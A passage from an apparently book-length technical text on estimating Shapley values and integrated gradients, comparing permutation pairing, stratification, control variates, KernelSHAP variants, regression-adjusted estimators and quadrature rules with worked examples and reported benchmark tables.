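$$[v(S_1)-v(\varnothing)]+[v(S_2)-v(S_1)]+\dots+[v(N)-v(S_{n-1})]=v(N)-v(\varnothing),$$

because every intermediate output appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Each order satisfies efficiency exactly, and so does any average of orders. The completeness gap, the difference between the sum of the estimates and the change in output, is zero after one order and still zero after a million. It can reveal a programming error or randomness in the model's output, but it carries no information about the accuracy of the individual attributions.

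A feature that never affects the output gets exactly zero in every sample. Symmetry holds only on average. For $x_1x_2$, each order gives all the credit to whichever feature comes second, even though the two are interchangeable.

Standard errors are the right check because they measure how much the estimates would change with new orders, but they can mislead when the sample is small and large contributions are rare. For example, in a product of ten features that each move from 0 to 1, a feature contributes 1 if it comes last in the order and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is 0.1. In 20 random orders, there is a 12% chance that a given feature never comes last. Both the estimate and its estimated standard error are then zero, which wrongly suggests that the estimate is exact.

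### Pairing an order with its reverse

Sampling more orders always reduces the noise, but choosing the orders better can reduce it without extra computation. The simplest scheme, antithetic sampling, follows each random order with its reverse. A feature near the front of one order is near the back of the other. If its contribution depends on how many features are already present, a low value tends to be paired with a high one, so their average varies less than it would with two independent orders.

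Let $\gamma_i$ be the covariance between feature $i$'s contributions in an order and in its reverse. The variance from $K$ pairs is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2+\gamma_i}{2K},$$

compared with $\sigma_i^2/(2K)$ for the same number of independent orders. Both estimates are unbiased, because the reverse of a random order is itself a random order. In the running example, one order gives $(0, 1.2)$ and its reverse gives $(1.0, 0.2)$. Their average is $(0.5, 0.7)$, the exact Shapley values. Here $\sigma_1^2=0.25$ and $\gamma_1=-0.25$, so the variance is zero.

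The manual of the widely used SHAP software had stated that paired sampling is exact when no interaction involves more than two features. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, found no proof in the literature and supplied one, showing that a single order and its reverse are enough. The reason follows from the elementary value functions in Shapley's uniqueness argument. If interactions involve at most two features, the value function is a constant plus a weighted sum of functions of the form "feature $i$ is present" and "features $i$ and $j$ are both present". For a function of the first kind, feature $i$ gets the same credit in every order. For a function of the second kind, whichever of $i$ and $j$ comes later gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives that credit to the other feature, so each averages half, as the Shapley value requires.

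The calculation takes $2n$ evaluations, or 200 for a hundred features. The condition applies to the value function, so the model can be strongly nonlinear. For example, the square in $x_1^2x_2$ does not violate it.

Pairing is no longer exact when an interaction involves more than two features. For $x_1x_2x_3$, with every feature moving from 0 to 1, a pair gives 1/2 to the first and last features in the order and 0 to the middle one, while the correct values are all 1/3. Each feature's estimate from one pair has variance 1/18, half that of the average over two independent orders. Mayer and Wüthrich give an example that combines both cases, a value function that adds a pairwise interaction between features 1 and 2 to an exponential term in features 3, 4 and 5.

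| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.112 | 0.600 | 0.784 |
| One order and its reverse | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.552 | 1.481 | 0.343 |

The first two estimates are exact. The other three are far off, but they add up to 0.272, the same total as the true values. Features in separate terms do not affect each other's contributions, so the cancellation that makes the overall total correct also happens within each term.

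Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, offer a more general explanation of why pairing helps. Any value function splits into an even part, which is the same for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two:

$$v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}2,\qquad v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}2 .$$

They show that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part, and they use this to explain pairing in regression estimators. The same fact explains paired orders. If the features in $S$ come before $i$ in one order, then all the features outside $S\cup\{i\}$ come before $i$ in the reverse. The two contributions of $i$ cancel for the even part and are identical for the odd part. Pairing therefore removes all the noise from the even part but uses two orders for each draw of the odd part. It reduces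 the variance for a feature if the even part accounts for more than half of that variance.

Jansma warns that pairing can also increase the variance. Suppose the output is 1 when feature 1 is present with exactly one of features 2 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Feature 1 then contributes 1 when it is in the middle of the order and 0 when it is at either end. Reversing an order of three leaves the middle feature in place, so feature 1 contributes the same amount in both orders of a pair, and the variance of the estimate is double that from the same number of independent orders.

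Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Mitchell and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees on six tabular datasets with 8 to 107 features, because TreeSHAP could compute exact values for these models for comparison. They explained ten predictions per dataset, averaged over 100 reference inputs and repeated every estimate 25 times. Reverse pairs had the lowest error of the existing methods in every experiment, ahead of independent orders, stratified sampling and two versions of sampling based on Owen's integral.

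The two orders in a pair are not independent, so each pair average counts as a single observation, and the standard error is calculated from the spread of the $K$ pair averages. Mayer and Wüthrich repeated paired sampling many times on small exponential value functions and found that the actual spread closely matched the theoretical one. If pair averages from different orders differ, the model must have interactions among three or more features.

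### Stratifying by subset size

A feature is equally likely to occupy each of the $n$ positions in a random order, so its Shapley value is the average of its mean marginal contributions at those positions. When orders are drawn independently, a feature may land in some positions more often than in others. Stratified sampling fixes the number of draws at each position, which removes the part of the variance due to differences between positions.

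In the running example, feature 1 contributes 0 in first place and 1 in second place, so one draw from each position gives exactly 0.5. Stratification also gives the exact value in the three-feature example where pairing backfired, because feature 1's contribution there depends only on its position. It helps less with an interaction between two features among many, because the contribution then depends on whether the partner has already arrived, and position only changes the probability of that. Stratification removes about a third of the variance in this case, while a reverse pair would remove all of it.

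The number of samples required is the larger obstacle. Classic stratified sampling draws separate samples for every combination of feature and position. Mitchell and colleagues put the minimum at $2n^2$ samples, almost 23,000 for their 107-feature dataset, and left the method out for the two datasets with the most features.

Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*, get around this by splitting each marginal contribution in two. The Shapley value is the weighted average output of the subsets that contain feature $i$, minus the weighted average output of the subsets that lack it:

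$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,v(S\cup\{i\})-\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,v(S),$$

where $w_S$ is the usual Shapley weight. One can estimate the two averages from different subsets, so a single evaluation can serve many features. Their algorithm SVARM alternates between two kinds of draw. The output of a subset from the first kind updates the "with" average of every feature in it, and the output of a subset from the second kind updates the "without" average of every feature outside it. The sampling probabilities ensure that each average gets the right weights, which keeps the estimate unbiased. With 100 features, one evaluation updates about 19 averages.

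Stratified SVARM keeps two averages for every feature and subset size, one over subsets with the feature and one over subsets without it. Each new subset updates the "with" average of every feature it contains and the "without" average of every other feature. Kolpaczki and colleagues tested it on a text classifier, an image classifier and a tree model, with 14 features each. A version that never evaluates the same subset twice came close to KernelSHAP, a regression estimator, and both had clearly lower errors than the other methods.

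However, SVARM subtracts averages over different subsets, so its noise depends on how much the output itself varies. For a model without interactions, one random order gives exact Shapley values, while SVARM stays noisy because large subsets have different outputs from small ones. Its estimates also do not add up exactly to the total being attributed. Fumagalli and colleagues compared the methods on eight tasks with 14 to 101 features, at about 100 evaluations per feature. Permutation sampling had the lower mean squared error on six tasks, by factors of roughly 6 to 32. SVARM's error was lower by a factor of about two on the other two, which had 14 and 16 features. On most of these tasks, reusing every evaluation did not make up for losing the direct before-and-after comparison.

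### Control variates

A control variate is a second quantity, measured on the same random draws, whose true value we already know. If the sample overestimates the second quantity, it has probably misjudged the first by a related amount, and we can correct for that. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, apply this idea with a simple approximation to the model. Let $\psi_i$ be the approximation's exact Shapley value for feature $i$, and $\hat\psi_i$ its estimate from the same orders. The corrected estimate is

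$$\hat\phi_i^{\,\text{CV}}=\hat\phi_i-c\,(\hat\psi_i-\psi_i).$$

The correction averages to zero for any fixed $c$, so it adds no bias. The best $c$ multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes only a quarter of the variance, and removing 90% requires a correlation of about 0.95.

Goldwasser and Hooker use a second-order Taylor expansion when absent features take values from reference inputs regardless of which features are present. This expansion is the quadratic function that matches the model's value, slopes and curvature at the input, and a formula gives its Shapley values directly. A linear approximation would be useless with a fixed baseline, because its contributions are the same in every order and so can't vary with the sampling noise.

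For the running example, the expansion around $(1,1)$ gives feature 1 a contribution of −1 in first place and 1 in second place, so its Shapley value is 0. The best $c$ is 0.5. If feature 1 comes first, the corrected estimate is $0-0.5(-1)=0.5$, and if it comes second, it is $1-0.5(1)=0.5$. The expansion puts feature 1's Shapley value at 0 instead of 0.5, and yet it removes all the noise, because only the correlation matters. (With just two possible orders, perfect correlation is easy to get.)

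Goldwasser and Hooker tested the method on one simulated dataset and four real ones. They explained 40 inputs for each combination of dataset and model, and estimated each input's Shapley values 50 times, using 1,000 sampled subsets per estimate. The table shows the reduction in variance for permutation sampling when absent features take values from reference inputs in this way. Each figure is the median for the five features with the highest Shapley values.

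| Model | Simulated | Bank marketing | Breast cancer | Census | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10% | 76% | 75% | 33% | 83% |
| Neural network | 9% | 8% | 76% | 4% | 55% |
| Random forest | 31% | 18% | 19% | 4% | 15% |

Goldwasser and Hooker mention variance reductions as high as 90% in their introduction, and some settings reach that. For one feature of the logistic regression on bank data, the reduction was at least 90% at every sample size. Neural networks did much better with the conditional rule, which needs a different expansion, with reductions of 58% to 92% for permutation sampling. An 83% reduction has about the same effect as sampling six times as many orders, while a 4% reduction makes almost no difference. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest that neural networks are less smooth, so a quadratic fits them poorly away from the input. Random forests have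 no useful derivatives, so the expansion has to use differences between widely spaced points.

They estimate $c$ from the same sample, which could introduce some bias. To check for this, they compared the sum of the attributions with its known total. The check is somewhat informative because they drew separate orders for each feature, so the sum could differ from the total. They found no sign of bias, though the check would miss errors that cancel between features.

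Goldwasser and Hooker also say that their method can add to the benefit of schemes such as those of Mitchell and colleagues. This is wrong for reverse pairs with a fixed baseline. The quadratic expansion has no interactions among more than two features, so each pair gives the expansion's Shapley values exactly. The difference $\hat\psi_i-\psi_i$ is therefore always zero, and the correction has no effect.

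### Well-spread sets of orders

Two similar feature orders give similar marginal contributions, so the second adds little information. Mitchell and colleagues measure the similarity of two orders by counting the pairs of features that appear in opposite sequence, then look for sets of orders that are far apart. An order and its reverse differ on every pair, so the two orders used in antithetic sampling form the smallest such set.

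Four methods extend this idea. Kernel herding builds the set one order at a time, trying 25 random candidates at each step and keeping the one least similar to the orders already in the set. Under certain conditions, its error falls as $1/M$ rather than $1/\sqrt M$. Sequential Bayesian quadrature is a more elaborate variant that also gives the orders unequal weights. The orthogonal method treats orders as points on a sphere. It draws $n-1$ random directions at right angles to each other, adds their opposites, and turns each direction into an order by sorting its coordinates. Each of the resulting $2(n-1)$ orders is uniformly random on its own, so the estimate remains unbiased. The fourth method converts Sobol points, a standard evenly spaced sequence, into orders in the same way.

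One measure of a set's quality is its discrepancy. The estimation error is at most the discrepancy times a number that describes how irregularly the contributions vary with the order. Mitchell and colleagues report these averages for sets of 1,000 orders:

| Method | Discrepancy, 10 features | Discrepancy, 200 features | Seconds to generate, 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse pairs | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
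| Kernel herding | 0.013 | 0.026 | 243 |
| Orthogonal | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.6 |
| Sobol | 0.018 | 0.023 | 2.0 |

Herding halves the bound for 10 features, but for 200 features it barely lowers the bound and takes four minutes. The measured errors on the tree models followed the same pattern. Herding and Bayesian quadrature did well on the datasets with 8 and 10 features but did worse than reverse pairs on those with 90 and 107. The orthogonal method matched reverse pairs for small samples and had lower error on all six datasets as the samples grew. Sobol orders did worse than reverse pairs on four of the six. But on the ResNet50 images, Sobol orders had the lowest estimated error for all eight images, while the other new methods were not significantly better than reverse pairs.

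Reverse pairs are therefore a sensible default for permutation sampling, since they take one extra line of code and no extra evaluations. The orthogonal method is worth trying when the budget allows several times $2(n-1)$ orders. Orders within one of these sets are dependent, so $s_i/\sqrt M$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the sampled contributions, is no longer a valid standard error. A valid one can be computed from how much the estimates vary between several complete sets generated with different random seeds.

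## Regression estimators that reuse every evaluation

Permutation sampling uses each model output for at most two features, while SVARM uses each output for many but is usually noisier. Regression uses each output for every feature by fitting a simple model to the sampled outputs and taking the Shapley values from the fitted model.

### Shapley values as regression coefficients

Suppose each feature $i$ adds a fixed amount $\beta_i$ to the output whenever it is present. If the features interact, no choice of amounts reproduces the whole value function, but we can look for the best fit by weighted least squares:

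$$\min_{\beta}\sum_{0<|S|<n}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

subject to $\sum_i\beta_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The constraint is the efficiency axiom. It takes the place of the weights for the empty and the full set, which would be infinite.

With these weights, the best-fitting amounts are exactly the Shapley values. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, trace the result to a 1988 paper by Charnes and co-authors. To see why it holds, solve the constrained problem. The solution is a weighted sum of the entries $v(S)$, and the coefficient of $v(S)$ in $\beta_i$ is

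$$c_i(S)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{|S|\binom{n}{|S|}} & \text{if } i\in S,\\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{(n-|S|)\binom{n}{|S|}} & \text{if } i\notin S.\end{cases}$$

Written out in factorials, these are the coefficients in Shapley's formula.

The running example has only two subsets between empty and full, and they have equal weights. Least squares fits $\beta_1$ to $v(\{1\})=0$ and $\beta_2$ to $v(\{2\})=0.2$, subject to $\beta_1+\beta_2=1.2$. The individual values fall short of this total by 1.0, and the fit splits the shortfall equally, giving $\beta_1=0.5$ and $\beta_2=0.7$.

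### KernelSHAP

The full regression needs all $2^n$ outputs. KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, instead draws $m$ subsets with probabilities proportional to $\mu(S)$, evaluates the model on each, and fits the amounts under the same constraint. It uses ordinary least squares because the sampling probabilities already account for the weights. This takes at most $m+2$ model evaluations, including the baseline and the input.

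The constraint makes the estimates add up to the right total for any sample, so the completeness gap can't be used to judge their accuracy, just as in permutation sampling. Unlike permutation sampling, KernelSHAP can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that never affects the output.

To write down the solution, represent each sampled subset by a vector $z$ with a 1 for every present feature and a 0 for every absent one. Two averages summarise the sample:

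$$\hat A=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m z_kz_k^{\top},\qquad \hat b=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m z_k\bigl(v(z_k)-v(\varnothing)\bigr).$$

The matrix $\hat A$ records how often each pair of features appeared together, and $\hat b$ records the outputs that went with each feature. With $T=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$ for the total and $\mathbf 1$ for a vector of ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\hat b-T}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right).$$

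Both averages are unbiased, but the estimate may not be, because it inverts one and multiplies the result by the other, which comes from the same subsets. Inverting does not preserve averages. For example, a number equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 averages 0.5, but its inverse averages about 2.08 instead of 2. Covert and Lee conclude that KernelSHAP converges to the Shapley values as the sample grows, but that the size of its bias for a finite sample is hard to determine.

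We can compute the bias exactly in a small case, the function $x_1x_2x_3$ with a fourth feature that has no effect, where every feature moves from 0 to 1. KernelSHAP needs at least three subsets to determine a solution. Averaged over all samples of three subsets that do so, its estimate for the fourth feature is $-1/140$, or about −0.007, where the correct value is 0. The standard deviation of that estimate is about 0.55, so the bias is tiny next to the noise even with the smallest workable sample.

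### The unbiased version

Covert and Lee remove the bias by noticing that $\hat A$ does not need estimating. It depends only on which subsets come up, and we know their probabilities. In the exact matrix $A$, every diagonal entry is ½, because each feature is present in half of the draws on average, and a short sum gives the remaining entries. Their unbiased KernelSHAP uses $A$ in place of $\hat A$ and estimates only the part that involves the model:

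$$\bar b=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m z_kv(z_k)-\tfrac12\mathbf 1\,v(\varnothing).$$

The solution is now linear in the only remaining random quantity, so it is unbiased. Its variance has an explicit formula and falls as $1/m$.

In Covert and Lee's census test with 250 runs, variance made up nearly all of the error for both the original and unbiased versions. The original had negligible bias and much lower variance. The unbiased version has a true bias of zero, but its plotted bias was higher than the original's because the average of 250 noisy runs is still noisy.

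A second test covered 100 predictions on each of four datasets. The table shows how many samples each version needed to reach the same mean squared error, relative to the fastest. "Paired" means every sampled subset comes with its complement.

| | Census | Bank marketing | German Credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
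| Original | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing a negligible bias therefore multiplied the required sample size by at least 24 without pairing. The running example suggests why. With one sampled subset, KernelSHAP gives $(0,1.2)$ or $(1.0,0.2)$, while the unbiased version gives $(0.6,0.6)$ or $(0.4,0.8)$, which is closer to the Shapley values. If we add 10 to every model output, the Shapley values and KernelSHAP's results stay the same, but the unbiased version gives feature 1 either 10.6 or −9.6. Its noise depends on how large the outputs are, whereas KernelSHAP's depends on how far they are from an additive fit, a distance that is much smaller for most real models.

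Pairing, like reversing an order, helps because it cancels the even part of the value function. Paired KernelSHAP is therefore exact when interactions involve at most two features, as soon as the sampled subsets determine a solution. In the unbiased version, however, pairing can increase the variance of the attributions. With three features and $v(S)=|S|-1.5$, it doubles the variance for the same number of evaluations. Covert and Lee state that pairing lowers the variance of every attribution in this version for any value function, but their proof only covers the entries of $\bar b$.

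KernelSHAP has no simple variance formula, but in Covert and Lee's tests its variance also fell as $1/m$. They suggest calculating several estimates from smaller batches during the run, measuring their spread, and scaling it down to the full sample size. This gives approximate confidence intervals and a stopping rule, such as stopping once the largest standard error is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions.

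### Leverage SHAP

KernelSHAP samples subsets in proportion to their regression weights, which is sensible but not necessarily the best choice. Musco and Witter instead sample subsets according to their leverage scores. A data point's leverage score measures how strongly the regression's fitted value at that point depends on the value observed there. Points with high leverage are hard to replace, so a sample should rarely miss them.

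Calculating leverage scores for all $2^n$ subsets would normally take the exponential work that sampling is meant to avoid. Musco and Witter prove that once the constraint is built into the regression, the score of a subset $S$ is proportional to $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$. Sampling then only requires drawing a size uniformly from 1 to $n-1$ and drawing a subset of that size uniformly. Because these probabilities no longer match $\mu(S)$, the regression has to reweight each sampled subset.

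The two schemes differ most in how often they draw the smallest and largest subsets. With 100 features, about 19.5% of KernelSHAP's draws have exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, compared with 2% of Leverage SHAP's. Leverage SHAP draws more medium-sized subsets instead.

Leverage SHAP comes with a guarantee. With a number of evaluations of order

$$n\log\frac n\delta+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta},$$

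the estimate's weighted squared misfit over all subsets is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible misfit, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This bounds the quality of the fit, but a bound on the attributions follows from it. If $R$ is the smallest possible misfit, calculated with weights $\mu(S)/(n-1)$, then the squared error summed over the features is exactly $n$ times the excess misfit, and so at most $n\varepsilon R$. For an additive value function, $R$ is zero and the estimate is exact. With strong interactions, $R$ is large, and the same guarantee allows a large error.

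In Musco and Witter's experiments, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP software, which already uses pairing and avoids repeated subsets. The advantage was largest when there were many features relative to the number of evaluations. Musco and Witter note that later work proved finite-sample guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

### Correcting a fitted model by sampling

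An additive fit can only absorb the additive part of the value function. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, allow any fitted function $f$ whose own Shapley values are quick to calculate, and use sampling to correct what it misses. By linearity, the Shapley values of $v$ are those of $f$ plus those of the remainder $v-f$. Their estimator calculates the first part exactly and samples the second:

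$$\tilde\phi_i=\phi_i(f)+\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{c_i(S_k)}{p(S_k)}\bigl[v(S_k)-f(S_k)\bigr].$$

Here $p(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$, and $c_i(S)$ is the Shapley coefficient from above. If every subset can be drawn, the correction averages to $\phi_i(v-f)$ for any fixed $f$, so even a poor fit adds no bias. A good fit leaves small remainders and so little noise. In the example with 10 added to every output, $f$ would include the 10, leaving it out of the remainders.

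The argument fails if the same subsets are used to both fit and correct $f$, because a flexible model matches its own training data too closely and the remainders look too small. Witter and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting, in which they split the sample into ten parts, fit $f$ on nine, correct it on the tenth, and average the results over the ten choices of held-out part. They also prove that the squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ times a weighted sum of the squared remainders, with probability $1-\delta$, given a number of samples proportional to $n/(\varepsilon\delta)$.

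They tested an additive $f$ (Linear MSR) and boosted trees (Tree MSR), where MSR stands for maximum sample reuse. The table gives squared error divided by the squared size of the true attributions, in units of $10^{-4}$, at 40 evaluations per feature.

| | Adult (census) | Bike sharing | Breast cancer | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 42.6 | 58.7 | 10.7 | 14.8 |
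| KernelSHAP | 15.7 | 28.1 | 23.0 | 8.8 |
| Leverage SHAP | 5.4 | 19.1 | 9.7 | 4.6 |
| Linear MSR | 8.3 | 22.0 | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| Tree MSR | 0.2 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

Results differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On breast cancer, permutation sampling had less than half the error of KernelSHAP. Tree MSR's lead should also be discounted somewhat, because the model being explained was a random forest for datasets with 30 or more features, and trees are well suited to approximating one. Random forests were used there because their exact Shapley values can be calculated. With only a few evaluations per feature, Tree MSR does worse than KernelSHAP because the trees have too little data to learn from.

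### When a small bias is worth accepting

A biased estimator has a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one if its variance is lower by more than its squared bias. Covert and Lee's experiment is one example, although their two estimators also differ in how they use the outputs.

Linear MSR and Leverage SHAP make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in cross-fitting. If the additive fit uses all the samples, the correction term is exactly zero and Linear MSR becomes Leverage SHAP. Linear MSR, the unbiased version, had only 17% higher error on average, and it had lower error on three of the eight datasets.

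With trees, the biased version, which omits cross-fitting, usually had the higher error. Witter and colleagues compared the two versions on each of the eight datasets, using 14 ways of weighting the marginal contributions, one of which gives the Shapley value. Cross-fitting gave the lower error in 90 of the 112 combinations, and the error without it was typically 1.8 times as large. The biased version ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, so it can still make sense when evaluating the model takes little compute.

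Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, give a formula that covers all of these estimators. For a large enough sample, the mean squared error is approximately

$$\frac1m\sum_i\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{c_i(S)}{p(S)}\bigl(v(S)-h(S)\bigr)\right],$$

where $h$ is a surrogate, a stand-in for the value function that the estimator uses openly or implicitly. For unbiased KernelSHAP, $h$ is zero. For KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, it is the best additive fit. The formula explains why the unbiased version is so noisy on models with large outputs and weak interactions.

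The formula has no bias term because the bias is part of a remainder that shrinks faster. For a fixed number of features, the paper's bounds imply that the squared bias of KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP falls at least as fast as $1/m^2$ in the sample size $m$, while the variance falls as $1/m$. The proof adds a small penalty to the regression to keep it stable.

This works only if all the subsets go into one regression. Averaging a thousand KernelSHAP runs with three subsets each would not reduce the bias of −0.007 from the four-feature example. For the same reason, the estimate should come from the full regression, not from an average over the small batches that Covert and Lee use to measure the spread.

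### Choosing subsets with a surrogate

An analyst can choose two parts of the error formula, the surrogate $h$ and the sampling probabilities $p$. The estimators described so far fix $p$ in advance. Liu and colleagues propose EASE (Efficiency-Aware Surrogate-adjusted Estimator), which learns both $h$ and $p$ from the model's outputs.

EASE uses 20% of its evaluations for a pilot sample. It fits a surrogate to the pilot outputs, then raises the sampling probability of the subset sizes where the surrogate's error is largest, and repeats these two steps three times. All subsets of the same size keep the same probability, because it would be impossible to learn a separate one for each of the $2^n$ subsets. EASE then draws the main sample, refits the surrogate with two-fold cross-fitting and corrects it by sampling, much as in regression-adjusted Monte Carlo. The fit minimises the variance in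 the error formula instead of the ordinary distance between $h$ and $v$.

On artificial value functions with 40 features, EASE had lower error than Regression MSR at every budget when both used the same kind of surrogate. The gap narrowed as the share of variation from single features and pairs rose from 25% to 75%, because the surrogate then left less variation for better sampling to reduce. Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on six real tasks, with up to 200 evaluations per feature or data source. A simple version of EASE, with an additive surrogate plus two terms for subset size, had the lowest error over most of that range. Its lead was clear on an image classifier and on two tasks that divide credit among sources of training data, but Regression MSR came close on the three tabular feature-attribution tasks.

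*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) picks subsets one at a time. Its surrogate for the value function is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every subset. The model treats two subsets as similar if they differ in few features, and it learns how much each feature matters for that similarity. Because Shapley values are linear in the value function, the uncertainty about the subsets' values determines a covariance matrix for the Shapley values.

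The procedure starts with $n+1$ subsets drawn as in Leverage SHAP. At each later step, it chooses the subset with the highest expected information gain about all the Shapley values together, which means the subset that minimises

$$\log\det\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\phi\mid\text{outputs so far},\,v(S)\bigr).$$

For fixed similarity weights, this covariance depends on which subsets have been evaluated, not on the model's outputs for them. The outputs influence the choice only because ShaplEIG refits the weights as it goes. This lets it distinguish between subsets of the same size, which Leverage SHAP and EASE can't do. The final estimates are the Shapley values of the surrogate's predictions. Without a sampling correction, they can be biased, but they become exact once every subset has been evaluated.

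Rundel and colleagues compared mean squared errors at equal numbers of evaluations, up to 512, on 15 tasks with 8 to 101 players. Six of the tasks explained individual predictions. ShaplEIG had the lowest error at every budget on most tasks, and on the others its error was slightly higher than the best method's over a small range of budgets. Regression MSR was the only established method that sometimes performed about as well. But with 101 features, 512 evaluations are only about five per feature, and Tree MSR is known to be weak with so few.

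Much of the gain comes from how the subsets are chosen. With the same Gaussian process, drawing subsets by leverage scores sometimes came close to ShaplEIG. For the largest prediction tasks, the simpler selection rules were slightly better than ShaplEIG during the first 100 steps. Always evaluating the subset with the most uncertain output often did worse than choosing at random, since a very uncertain output may carry little information about the Shapley values.

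Saving these evaluations takes extra computing time. Refitting the surrogate took up to about 2 minutes per step for tasks with at most 16 players, and up to about 25 minutes for the largest tasks, where ShaplEIG refits only at some steps. A model that handles a thousand inputs per second could evaluate all 65,536 subsets of 16 features in 66 seconds, which would give the exact Shapley values. ShaplEIG is meant for cases where each evaluation is slow or costs money, such as retraining a model or calling a large one that charges per call.

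## Approximating integrated gradients with finitely many gradients

A feature's integrated gradients attribution is a one-dimensional integral, so we don't need to average over subsets or orders of features. But a neural network's gradient along the path rarely has a formula we can integrate, so we use quadrature, which replaces the integral with a weighted sum of gradients at finitely many points. The sum has no random error, but its bias depends on how the gradient changes between those points.

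### Five quadrature rules

Write $g_i(\alpha)$ for the partial derivative with respect to feature $i$ at position $\alpha$ on the path. A quadrature rule consists of points $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_m$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$ that add up to 1. It gives the estimate

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\sum_{k=1}^m w_k\,g_i(\alpha_k).$$

We compute the approximation by evaluating the gradient at each of the $m$ inputs $x'+\alpha_k(x-x')$, taking the weighted average of these gradients, and multiplying each component by the corresponding feature's difference from the baseline. This takes $m$ gradient evaluations, however many features there are.

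Four common rules divide the path into $m$ equal steps and differ only in where they evaluate the gradient. For smooth $g_i$, the table gives the leading error of each rule's estimate of the integral, before multiplying by $x_i-x'_i$.

| Rule | Position of the gradients | Leading error |
|---|---|---|
| Left | start of each step | $-\dfrac{g_i(1)-g_i(0)}{2m}$ |
| Right | end of each step | $+\dfrac{g_i(1)-g_i(0)}{2m}$ |
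| Trapezoidal | average of start and end ($m+1$ gradients) | $+\dfrac{g'_i(1)-g'_i(0)}{12m^2}$ |
| Midpoint | middle of each step | $-\dfrac{g'_i(1)-g'_i(0)}{24m^2}$ |

The left rule uses the gradient at the start of a step for the whole step, so it is too low wherever the gradient rises. The right rule is too high by about the same amount, and averaging the two cancels most of the error. The midpoint rule's errors cancel similarly within each step, because it is too high in one half and too low in the other.

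Gauss-Legendre quadrature chooses both the positions and the weights to suit polynomials. With $m$ points there are $2m$ numbers to choose, enough to integrate every polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$ exactly. For other integrands with $2m$ continuous derivatives, the error is at most

$$\frac{(m!)^4}{(2m+1)\,[(2m)!]^3}\,\max_\alpha\bigl|g_i^{(2m)}(\alpha)\bigr|.$$

With five points, the factor in front of the derivative is about $4\times10^{-13}$.

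In the running example, $g_1=2\alpha^2$ and $g_2=\alpha^2+0.2$, and a single midpoint gave $(0.5, 0.45)$ instead of the exact $(0.667, 0.533)$. With two gradients, the rules give the following results.

| Rule | Points | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.575 |
| Right | 0.5, 1 | 1.25 | 0.825 | 2.075 |
| Trapezoidal | 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Midpoint | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5125 | 1.1375 |
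| Gauss-Legendre | 0.211, 0.789 | 0.667 | 0.533 | 1.2 |

The Gauss-Legendre result is exact because both integrands are polynomials of degree 2. The left rule needs 1,000 gradients to bring feature 1 within 0.001 of its target, while the midpoint rule needs 13. Switching rules requires almost no work. *Integrated Gradients*, the manual page for the open-source explanation library Alibi, lists all five rules as options.

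### Why ReLU networks converge more slowly

The error formulas assume that the gradient changes smoothly along the path. But in a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and is constant in between because the network is linear there.

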